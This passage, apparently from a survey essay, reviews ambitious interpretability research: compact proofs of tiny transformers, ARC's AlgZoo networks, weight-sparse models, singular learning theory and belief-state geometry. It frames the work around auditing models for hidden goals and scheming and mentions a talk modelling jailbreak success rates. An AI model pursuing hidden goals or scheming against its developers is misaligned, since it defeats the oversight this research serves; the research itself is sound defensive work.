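An auditor who has tested a few circuits can't rule out that a model has a hidden goal, because such a goal might depend on a part of the network that nobody examined. That would take an account of the whole network. Researchers who want such an account call their work ambitious interpretability. They often describe the aim as "full understanding", a phrase with at least five meanings.

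### Five meanings of "full understanding"

The differences are easier to see in a very small network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

In the most demanding sense, understanding a whole network means that one person can answer any question about it unaided. Someone could perhaps do this for the four-number network. For a large language model it is hopeless, since that person would have to know everything the model has learned.

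In a weaker sense, a person understands a whole network if they can answer any single question about it, given time to study the relevant parts. They don't have to remember the whole network, but they do need to know which parts are relevant and that no other part would change the answer.

Someone might also understand a network by rewriting it as readable code. *MINAR* (2026) gets close to this with a graph neural network, which passes information between connected points. The network was trained to find shortest distances, and the method extracts a minimal circuit that carries out the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which repeatedly checks whether going through a neighbour would be shorter. If B is 5 miles from A by the direct road, but C is 2 miles from A and 1 mile from B, the algorithm lowers the distance to B from 5 to 3. The researchers had good reason to expect this algorithm because graph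 networks are known to suit it, whereas nobody has a candidate program for Claude.

Readable code also tends to leave out a network's mistakes. The program "return the largest number" matches a typical four-number network on 99.92% of inputs. But there are about 16.8 million (64⁴) possible inputs, so the two disagree on roughly 13,000 of them. An auditor looking for rare misbehaviour would care most about those inputs.

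A fourth meaning is that someone can prove a bound on the network's behaviour, such as "it is right on at least 95% of inputs". As with the adding network, one could prove this by running the network on every input, without knowing how it works.

Finally, understanding a network might mean being able to predict what it will do in new conditions, which is probably what a safety team wants most. But predictions can also come from a rule of thumb that has worked so far, without anyone knowing when it will fail.

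### Whether people could understand it at all

The first three meanings assume that a person can understand what the network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They think interpretability cannot succeed without some version of it.

A network may use concepts that people don't have. This is not a serious problem if people can learn them, as a chemist might learn a new kind of structure from AlphaFold. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry about "alien concepts", which affect what the network does but which no human could understand, whatever the explanation. The strong version of the principle is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of such a system, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it.

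Both versions apply only to intelligences within "some explanatory complexity class". The idea comes from computing, where any universal computer can simulate any other. Perhaps any mind above some threshold can similarly understand any other mind in its class. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't define these classes, so nobody can test the principle yet. They also don't argue that either version is true, and they ask philosophers and complexity theorists to work on the principle.

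If even the weak version is false, people cannot understand most of what matters in these networks, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability researchers should consider working on something else. If only the strong version is false, much of the field could carry on as before, but an auditor might miss a hidden goal because it is in the part people can't understand. Limits on human understanding would affect proofs less than readable explanations, because a computer can check a proof that no person could follow. People would still need to understand the statement it proves.

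Even if the strong version of the principle is true, a model could still take centuries to understand, because this version allows people as much time as they need. It also allows them good explanations, memory devices and other tools.

### Levels of analysis

Researchers can also ask for less than everything. Cognitive scientists face a similar problem with the brain, and many of them use three levels of analysis proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, apply these levels to trained networks. For the four-number network, they would look like this:

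- **Computational theory** describes what the system computes. The network returns the largest of four numbers.
- **Representations and algorithms** describe how it does so. Its attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to.
- **Implementation** describes what carries out the algorithm, which here means particular weights and matrix multiplications on a chip.

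Engineers already know the implementation of every network they train. Interpretability is mostly about the middle level, which Davies and Khakzar divide into semantic interpretation, the study of what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, the study of what it does with those representations. Researchers can succeed at one without the other. For example, they know that GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a circle, but not what it uses the circle for.

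Researchers also have to choose how precise an explanation should be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that we can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision. They add that researchers must also choose how to measure precision, and that both choices depend on what the explanation is for. A rough explanation may be enough for steering a model, but a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a much more precise one.

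An aim such as "describe the algorithm well enough to predict 95% of the outputs on ordinary text" is much more modest than full understanding, and researchers can tell when they have reached it. But it leaves out details that might matter. In the four-number network, attention also depends very slightly on a number's position, and some information bypasses the attention head. Neither has much effect on the output, but a proof still has to account for both.

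### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

Gross and colleagues used compact proofs to measure how well they understood their networks. Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation. The argument shows that the calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of a given design, and the researchers then run the calculation on one network's weights. They measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Where they can't explain part of the network, they have to assume that it reduces accuracy as much as possible.

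The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. A shorter one uses the fact that an attention head takes a weighted average, so if the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on sequences that mix them. That leaves at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations of numbers to consider. Even shorter proofs rely on the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

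| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% | about 1 billion |
| Three numbers at a time | about 34 million | 95.3% | about 16,000 |
| Two numbers at a time | about 2 million | 70.2% | about 8,000 |
| Two at a time, without the regrouping trick | about 2 million | 34.9% | about 8,000 |

The last column counts the quantities one would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully, if the proof's assumptions about the network's structure are right. Shorter proofs left fewer quantities to measure. But one has to judge a proof's length together with the accuracy it guarantees, because proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no work.

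The regrouping trick shows how an insight can improve a guarantee without making the proof longer. Suppose two parts of a network both depend on the number *y*. When *y* is 0, they contribute 0 and 10 to the right answer, and when *y* is 1, they contribute 10 and 0. The total is always 10. But adding the worst cases for each part separately gives 0 + 0 = 0, because it lets *y* be 0 in one part and 1 in the other. Someone who knows that the second part depends mainly on *y* can move its average for each *y* into the first part, which makes the calculated worst case 10. In the four-number networks, this trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

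This is a good measure of understanding because a wrong explanation can't produce a high guarantee. At worst, it yields a bound that is true but useless. The measure has two limits that matter for safety. A 95% guarantee doesn't identify the other 5% of inputs, and it holds only for the mix of inputs the researchers specified. Gross and colleagues add that their proofs didn't lead to any really new insights about the networks.

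The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger networks is noise. When a description is slightly wrong in many places, the errors usually partly cancel. Ten errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 3, but a proof has to allow for 10. In one version, Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that determine attention, and the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel.

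### Tiny networks that nobody fully understands

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that helped fund that work, avoids the problem by seeking an estimate instead of a guarantee. For ARC, explaining a network means using its structure to estimate how well it performs, without running it on examples. In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters on which other researchers can try this.

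One family of these networks takes a sequence of numbers and must output the position of the second largest. The smallest that ARC describes takes two numbers, so it only has to identify the smaller one. It has 10 parameters and makes about one mistake in 13,000. ARC found that it multiplies each number by a coefficient and compares the results. The coefficients depend on which of six regions the pair of numbers falls in. In four regions, the coefficients can be quite different without causing a mistake. In the other two, they have to be nearly equal, and they match to within about 1 part in 2,048. The network therefore makes mistakes only when the two numbers are almost the same, and the error rate this implies is very close to the measured rate.

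ARC judges whether it has fully understood a network by counting surprises in bits, where a yes-or-no check counts as one bit. In this network it checked the signs of the 10 parameters and the sizes of 4 of them, which added 14 bits. Comparing the coefficients in four regions added 4 more. The near-equality in each of the other two regions was a much bigger coincidence and added 11 bits. The total is 14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits. By this standard, an explanation is complete if its total is no higher than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the network. ARC thinks 40 bits is plausibly low enough.

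Checking a network region by region doesn't scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For a deep network, the surprises would soon add up to more bits than the weights contain. In the debate about ambitious interpretability, a mathematician asked whether a network might have an explanation for every small set of inputs but none for all of them together. For the same reason, a long enough list of local explanations is not an understanding of the network by ARC's standard.

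ARC more or less understands a network with 32 parameters that reads three numbers, but not one with 432 parameters that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC could describe five of the larger network's 16 neurons. One of them keeps track of the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent, and others compute similar maximums. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's neurons don't correspond to any in the hand-built one, so it doesn't explain how the trained network does the task.

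None of the concepts in this network seem alien. The largest number so far, for example, is an easy idea. But the network is hard to understand because most of the other neurons are densely connected, and small errors in the descriptions add up.

ARC challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as closely as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. Sampling is hard to beat because ten thousand random inputs are enough to measure an accuracy of 95.3% to within about 0.2 percentage points, and running such a small network that many times takes almost no computing.

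Volunteers have since described more of the neurons, largely by watching the network run, but ARC wants the relationships derived from the weights. No one appears to have met the challenge. Later in 2026, ARC wrote that good estimates for trained networks are hard to get "even for tiny models", and it launched a contest on an easier problem. The contest networks are larger but have random weights, so there is no learned behavior to explain. Contestants have to estimate the networks' average outputs using limited computation. ARC hopes to extend the methods to trained networks one training step at a time.

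The results so far are mixed. *predicting a network without running*, by the contestant jamesrahenry, reports that in the first phase, where the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons, methods that used formulas alone lost to methods that ran the network on well-chosen inputs. One team replaced every approximation in the standard formula method with the true value and found that the method would still have placed only about fifth. Two teams found that multiplying the formula's answer by about 0.992 made it three times better, but nobody could explain why, so this is an example of prediction without understanding.

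Formulas do better on wide, shallow networks. By jamesrahenry's measurements, the first-phase networks had almost exactly the shape at which the two approaches perform equally well. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* describes a second phase that uses networks four times as wide and half as deep and has a deadline of 17 October 2026. If the measurements are right, formulas should win in the second phase, but this would reflect the new shape as much as any progress in understanding.

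### Networks trained to be simpler

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model has very few connections, so the model can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

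To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a piece of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the error below a fixed level, then counted the remaining connections. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicts code equally well.

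The circuit for quotation marks has only 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so understanding everything they do would require explaining 32 more. That is manageable, and Gao and colleagues are optimistic that people could eventually trace such circuits without choosing a task first.

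Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If the signal is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would make nesting errors in long lists, and it did. This is understanding in the fifth sense. The prediction also held for dense models of similar ability, whose circuits the researchers had not examined.

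Weight-sparse models are so inefficient to train and run that Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models. They also haven't managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They have tried training a sparse model to imitate a dense one layer by layer, so that people could study the sparse model instead, but those results are preliminary. The circuits they explained by hand came from three tasks chosen because they looked simple, and each circuit took about a day's work.

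Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how far this simplicity extends to the rest of such a model. They removed randomly chosen nonzero weights from the MLP blocks, one at a time. A language model looked at the text where each removal had the most effect and wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is a number from 200 to 202". The researchers then restored the weight only where the rule applied. If removing the weight raises the error by 10 units and restoring it in those places brings the rise down to 2, the rule has recovered 80% of the effect. To pass, a rule had to apply to no more than half of the text and recover at least 75% of the effect, and restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover no more than 25%.

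| Model | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new texts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights fail the stricter test. A rule for when a weight matters also doesn't explain what the weight does. About 99% of that model's weights are zero, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim rightly leave them out of the percentages. Counting them as understood would raise the score from 15% to over 99% without improving anyone's understanding of the model.

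### Can progress be measured?

Leo Gao, the first author of the weight-sparse paper, thinks that researchers can make progress without first agreeing on a definition of full understanding. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, he describes two demanding tests. One replaces a network's activations with activations simulated from written explanations. The other, causal scrubbing, replaces whatever an explanation treats as irrelevant. If the explanation is complete, neither replacement should make the network perform worse. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests. Gao considers this good news because the field won't soon run out of things to measure. He compares interpretability with AI capabilities research, which has advanced quickly even though nobody can define artificial general intelligence precisely.

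A test on which every method scores zero can't show which method is better, so Gao wants researchers to use weaker tests for now and stricter ones as methods improve. There has been progress by this standard. The 2022 circuit for sentences about Mary and John contained 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels. The weight-sparse circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and they pass a slightly harder test. Since Gao wrote, Tigges and colleagues have also had some success with a version of the simulation test.

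Part of the improvement comes from changing the network. GPT-2 small was an existing model, while OpenAI trained the sparse models to have simple circuits. Gao admits that this difference makes the comparison harder, but he guesses that the techniques can be extended to existing models.

The comparison with capabilities is weaker than it looks. A model that solves more programming problems is more useful, whatever one thinks intelligence is, but a smaller circuit is valuable only if it means that people understand the network better. Gao and colleagues themselves call circuit size a proxy, and researchers who worked on SAEs also had metrics that improved every year. Gao is right that the field can measure something, but showing that it measures understanding still requires conceptual work.

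The leading commenter on Gao's post thinks full understanding is an unattainable goal if it means that a person can answer any question about a model, because AI systems take in much of the detail of the world and nobody can hold that much in their head. The commenter thinks that unlimited time to answer a single question would not make this easier, since being certain of the answer would require showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model changes it, which again takes all the detail. The commenter used to be more hopeful about settling for good arguments without certainty, but thinks that backup heads, like those in GPT-2 small, and heads that push against the right answer make this hard in practice. In any case, someone who settles for arguments without certainty might as well call the work pragmatic.

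The commenter's objection to the first goal seems right. In objecting to the second, the commenter assumes that anyone who rules out hidden structure must keep all the detail in their own head. But in the proofs by Gross and colleagues, a person only has to follow the general argument, and a computer goes through the weights. The guarantee of 95.3% covers all 16.8 million inputs, though nobody has looked at most of them. People can understand why the calculation is valid, so they aren't handing the question over to another mysterious system. The commenter therefore hasn't shown that the goal is impossible in principle. In practice, the evidence supports the commenter, given how quickly the guarantees weakened in a one-layer network and how little anyone can do with 432 parameters.

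A goal can be weaker than certainty and still be ambitious rather than pragmatic, so the last step of the argument is mistaken. Pragmatic researchers start from a safety problem and use whatever solves it. They would not spend months on a network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, when sampling measures its accuracy with very little compute. ARC does so because it wants a method that accounts for everything such a network does, and it has a definite standard for success that is much weaker than proof. The commenter may not object much to this, since they said that most of the ambitious research programmes are worth pursuing and that the disagreement is mainly about how people describe the goal.

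However, the middle goal does not require a person to understand the network. ARC wants an algorithm that produces the estimates, and the algorithm would count as a success even if nobody could tell from it why the estimates come out as they do. ARC accepts this and describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability".

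## Theories of what networks learn and why

ARC and most of the other researchers described so far start from a trained network, but some theorists start from the training data and the training process. If they could work out which structures training tends to produce, engineers would know what to look for. Without such a theory, the designers of SAEs had to assume that features are sparse directions, and the researchers who found the circle for the days of the week had to search for it.

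Two theories of this kind have made predictions about transformers. They are singular learning theory, which concerns how complex a solution a network will learn, and computational mechanics, which concerns what information a model must track to predict its data well.

### The local learning coefficient

Training moves a network's weights to a setting where the loss is low. From there, some changes to the weights raise the loss and others make no difference. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias and halving its output weights doesn't change what the network computes. Classical statistics often assumes that different weight settings produce different behavior. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models where this assumption fails.

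The theory's central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss lies within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* × ε^λ

apart from a logarithmic factor. Suppose a network has a single weight *w* and its loss is *w*². The loss is below ε when *w* lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. For ε = 0.0001, the two intervals are 0.02 and 0.2 long.

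The *w*⁴ minimum is flatter than the *w*² minimum, so more settings of *w* have a loss close to the minimum, and it takes less information to specify one of them. In this sense it is the simpler solution. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes λ as the number of additional bits needed to specify a setting whose loss is half as far above the minimum. λ is half a bit for *w*² and a quarter of a bit for *w*⁴.

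In an ordinary model, where the data determine all *d* weights, λ is *d*/2. A model with the loss (*u* + *v*)² has two weights, but λ is only 1/2, because raising *u* and lowering *v* by the same amount doesn't change the loss. The coefficient also doesn't depend on the units used to measure the weights. For example, λ is 1/2 for both *w*² and 100*w*², although the second loss is much more sharply curved. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that λ stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates.

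The coefficient matters for learning because of a result about Bayesian learners, which spread their confidence over all settings of the weights and update it as data arrive. After *n* examples, such a learner favours solutions for which

*nL* + λ log *n*

is low, where *L* is the loss. If the *w*² and *w*⁴ minima had the same loss, then after 10,000 examples the learner would favour *w*⁴ by a factor of about 10,000^(1/4), or 10, ignoring constants.

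A better fit can outweigh simplicity. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but a λ 10 higher. A Bayesian learner favours the simple solution until 0.01*n* exceeds 10 log *n*, at about 9,000 examples. The theory therefore suggests that learning proceeds in stages, with the learner switching to more complex solutions once there are enough data to justify them. Real networks learn by gradient descent, though, and Wang and Murfet acknowledge that it is still only a hypothesis that gradient descent finds the same solutions.

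### From measuring models to shaping them

Mathematicians can seldom calculate λ exactly. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) shows how hard this is even for small networks. Researchers instead estimate λ by sampling many weight settings near the trained weights and averaging how much the loss rises.

Hoogland and colleagues found in 2025 that these estimates change as small transformers pass from one stage of learning to the next. Another version varies one attention head at a time, and researchers have used it to follow heads as they specialise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the coefficient can differ between models with similar training losses, so it measures something that the loss doesn't. But it doesn't show which computation has changed, and researchers still have to look inside the network to find out.

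A newer measurement, the susceptibility, comes closer to doing this. It estimates how a part of the network would respond if a particular token in a particular context became slightly more common in the training data. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) grouped tokens that produce similar responses. According to Wang and Murfet, half of these groups in Pythia-14M matched SAE features from the larger Pythia-70M. This partial agreement between two such different methods is encouraging.

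Wang and Murfet then reversed the calculation of how data affect a network's structure. They chose a structure and calculated which data would encourage it, a method they call patterning. In one experiment, they used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to induction heads in a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters. They retrained the model with those tokens weighted at zero, one, two or four times the usual amount. Induction heads hardly formed when the weight was zero. At four times the usual weight, they formed sooner, and the model often had three instead of one or two.

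Someone without the theory might also have guessed that removing the reward for predicting repeated text makes a model learn less about repetition. A second experiment was a harder test of the theory. Transformers learned to tell whether a sequence of brackets was correctly nested, but the training data left out sequences like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting the brackets, and most models learned to count.

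Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise λ for only one of the two algorithms. They found that correctly nested sequences followed by two extra closing brackets raised it only for the nesting algorithm. Both algorithms reject such sequences, so adding them to the data doesn't directly teach a model which algorithm to use. But when Wang and Murfet retrained 100 models with more of these sequences, all 100 learned to count.

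Wang and Murfet's attempt to favour nesting matched the theory only in part. Average accuracy on the left-out sequences rose from 31% to 50%, as they had hoped. But they had chosen examples that were supposed to raise λ for the counting algorithm, and λ instead fell for both algorithms, with a larger fall for nesting. They suggest that their calculation holds only for very small changes to the data.

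This matters for safety because two models can perform equally well on every test and still behave differently elsewhere. But the method needs examples of both solutions before it can favour one. So a safety team would need a model with the hidden goal it wants to prevent, or at least a good imitation of one.

### A check against a known circuit

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested whether the coefficient identifies which parts of a larger model perform a task. They first used interventions to find a circuit for matching brackets in Pythia-1B. The circuit contained 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLP blocks. They then compared it with measurements of the loss landscape at 154 points in training.

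The usual sampling method moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. The resulting estimate doesn't describe the solution the model has learned. Ji and colleagues kept their samples close enough to the trained weights to preserve the predictions.

At the end of training, removing parts with higher coefficients also tended to change the predictions more, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 for brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified a circuit.

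The coefficient was less useful for watching the circuit form. An estimate that roughly counts the constrained directions in each part tracked changes in importance fairly well outside the circuit (correlation 0.47) but hardly at all inside it (0.09). Once the circuit existed, its parts became more important by relying more heavily on directions that were already constrained, which doesn't change the count.

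Ji and colleagues also checked how much the theory adds to ordinary curvature, which engineers already use to judge how important a weight is. Near the trained weights, fourth-power terms typically contributed about 0.03% of the estimate, so the distinction between *w*² and *w*⁴, which is central to the theory, had almost no effect in practice. The count kept growing as they looked at smaller and smaller rises in loss, so they never reached the limit that defines λ.

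This supports the criticism in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, which recommends relying less on that limit and more on quantities researchers observe, such as susceptibilities. The criticism comes from someone otherwise enthusiastic about the field. Ji and colleagues studied only one model and one artificial task, so the higher-order terms may matter more elsewhere.

### What a good predictor has to keep track of

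Computational mechanics starts from the data. Suppose a process repeats a fixed 0, a fixed 1 and a random digit, as in 0 1 1 0 1 0. An observer who joins partway through doesn't know the process's position in the cycle. This position is a hidden state, and a process that produces tokens as it moves between hidden states is a hidden Markov process. The observer's belief state is the list of probabilities for the hidden states:

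| Digits seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is random | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To update a belief state η after seeing a token *x*, we multiply it by a matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾, which gives the probability of moving between each pair of states while producing *x*. We then rescale the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

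An observer who has seen nothing and one who has seen "1, 0" make the same prediction about the next digit, but their belief states differ. If the next digit is 1, the second observer knows that the digit after it will be random, while the first is only two-thirds sure. A model that kept only its prediction for the next digit would therefore predict later digits less accurately.

With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Some processes have infinitely many belief states, and these form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted that a transformer trained only on the tokens would contain this fractal in its activations.

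They trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states and three tokens, then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final residual stream to the three probabilities. The mapped activations closely resembled the predicted fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared for the 80% of inputs they hadn't used to fit the map. When they randomly reassigned the belief states to different inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, which showed that the map hadn't produced the fractal by itself.

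In another process, many different belief states lead to the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states with an *R*² of 0.95, but matched differences between next-token predictions with an *R*² of only 0.31. As the theory predicts, the model had kept information about tokens beyond the next one, spread over several layers.

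The theory did not require the representation to be linear. A hand-built transformer solves the second task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues had shown that their transformer represents belief states, but not how it updates them.

### From fractals to ordinary text

These processes had three to five hidden states, whereas natural language would need so many that a full belief state could not fit in the residual stream. A model could save space by tracking independent parts of the world separately. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Transformers learn factored representations*, using five processes running side by side. Each process has a belief state of three numbers, two of which are independent. One combined belief state needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate ones need 5 × 2 = 10. With 20 such processes, a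 combined belief state would need about 3.5 billion dimensions, while separate ones would need 40.

The transformer received one token for each combination of outputs, with no indication that there were five processes. Its activations still settled into about 10 dimensions. When the processes weren't fully independent, the model first learned to treat them as if they were, which made its predictions less accurate, and later added dimensions to correct them. The result is promising for larger models, but these transformers had only four layers and the data were artificial.

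Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how a transformer could compute belief states. Ordinary belief updating goes one token at a time, but an attention head adds up contributions from many tokens at once. They changed the updating equations to fit the way attention works, and the new equations predicted different shapes for the activations just after the first attention layer. They also predicted attention patterns and the vectors that heads output. Simplex, the research group behind much of this work, reports that the predicted shapes fit well but not perfectly.

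Much less evidence comes from models trained on natural text. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found curved representations of beliefs about numerical data in Llama-3.2, an open model. Natural text is harder to study because nobody knows its hidden states, so researchers have no right answer to compare the activations with.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a hidden state to the text. A language model wrote ordinary documents while Jerpelea steered it in one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction usually stayed the same from one token to the next but sometimes switched to a neighbouring one on an imaginary ring. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on 400,000 of these documents.

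A linear probe recovered the belief state from the new model with an *R*² of 0.49. It picked the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was generated. On the same documents, a probe of a control model trained on text in which the direction jumped at random reached an *R*² of 0.41. Most of the probe's success therefore came from information about the current direction rather than about how directions follow one another.

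The ring is stronger evidence. The average activations for the eight directions partly formed a circle, and of the 2,520 possible orders around it, the true order fitted best. The control model didn't show this pattern. Jerpelea excluded tokens that came after a change of direction, because traces of the previous direction could have produced a ring by themselves. The result suggests one reason models might arrange the days of the week in a circle, though it doesn't show that those circles arose this way.

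In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for belief states in Gemma-2-9B without planting any first. Levinson found 13 groups of SAE entries whose activity seemed to fill a triangle or a similar shape. If such a shape represents beliefs, a position inside it should predict the next token better than any single entry does. Five groups passed some version of this test, but only one of them also gave good results when Levinson steered the model towards its corners. Those corners seemed to stand for first, second and third person, though one was hard to identify. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

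### Predictions, model size and tools

Computational mechanics has a better record of prediction than singular learning theory. The fractal would have been hard to guess without the theory, and the transformer could easily have used far more than 10 dimensions. Singular learning theory has predicted how a change in the data would shift training, but it doesn't predict which shapes or circuits will form.

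Timaeus, the nonprofit where Wang and Murfet work, says it has scaled its techniques based on singular learning theory to models with billions of parameters, and others have applied them to a reward model with 9 billion. But researchers learn more when they can check a result against an independent answer. The largest such test of the learning coefficient covered here used Pythia-1B and had mixed results. The largest for belief states used Jerpelea's model, which is about a tenth of that size.

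Neither theory has yet led to a monitor or a fix that a safety team could use on a model like Claude. Patterning is the closest, since it changes what a network learns, but it has worked only in small experiments. Simplex hopes to redesign SAEs around the shapes that its theory predicts. Jerpelea's documents might be useful sooner, because engineers could test SAEs and probes on text with a known hidden variable.

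### A mechanics of learning

Theory has already given engineers a useful method for choosing the learning rate, which sets how far a network's weights move at each training step. The best rate normally changes with the network's width, but theorists worked out how to scale a network so that the best rate stays nearly constant. Engineers can now find the best rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one, which saves a lot of computing power. The derivation assumes infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well in real ones.

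*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* presents this as one sign that a general theory is emerging. Its 14 authors call the theory "learning mechanics" and compare it to physics, and interpretability to biology. Other signs include exact solutions for how simplified networks train, and similar representations in models with different designs.

They think interpretability researchers could use such a theory to determine when their assumptions hold. Researchers often assume that features are directions, that a circuit occupies particular parts of a network, that only a few features matter for any input, and that complicated computations consist of simpler ones. Theorists might derive these assumptions from the data and the training process, or show where they fail. But the paper lists a formal definition of "feature" among its open questions, so researchers can't yet use the theory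 to decide what an SAE should extract.

One objection is that people have worked on such theories for decades without success. The paper replies that large models have given theorists many new regularities to explain, and that far more researchers are now involved. Another objection is that language models are too complicated. The learning-rate method answers this well, since it is useful without explaining a whole model.

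Some people also doubt the work is worthwhile if AI will soon understand itself better than we do. The paper replies that experts will probably stay involved and that human oversight needs a theory people can follow. The oversight point is more convincing because it would hold even if an AI discovered the theory.

A more serious problem for safety is that learning mechanics, as the paper describes it, would mostly predict averages and other coarse statistics, not the rare exceptions that matter to an auditor. The paper also acknowledges that the theory alone can't answer questions about what a model's internal states mean.

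*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) proposes handling rare exceptions with renormalisation, a method physicists use to find which small details still matter at larger scales. The work is so far a research programme. The paper cites SAEs as a good example of how theory can lead to a tool, though their record since has been mixed.

Physicists and interpretability researchers met to discuss such ideas in April 2026. PrincInt's *Statistical physics for ambitious interpretability*, a retrospective published in June, describes some talks that tried to connect theory with safety. One talk used a model of disordered magnets to derive how the success of jailbreaks grows with the number of attempts, and compared the result with realistic attacks. Another adapted a method for finding rare events in particle physics to look for unusual internal states in deployed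 language models.

Several talks at the meeting covered only physics or only applications, and many participants knew little about AI safety research. The organiser took some of the blame for not asking speakers to explain how their work fitted in, and planned fewer talks for the next meeting. PrincInt has since launched PIRAMID, a research division with separate teams for learning theory, interpretability applications and data.

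## The argument for theory that produces no tools

People who think theory is worth doing even when it produces no tools tend to rely on four claims:

1. Every tool assumes an account of what it measures, and the tool can't test that account by itself.
2. Behaviour alone can't settle some questions about a model, such as whether it is scheming (pretending to share its developers' goals while pursuing others).
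3. A method is more likely to keep working on new models if people know why it works.
4. Nobody can plan the most important discoveries by starting from an application and working backwards.

The claims come from different people, and some support conceptual work much more directly than others.

### Tools rest on ideas they can't check

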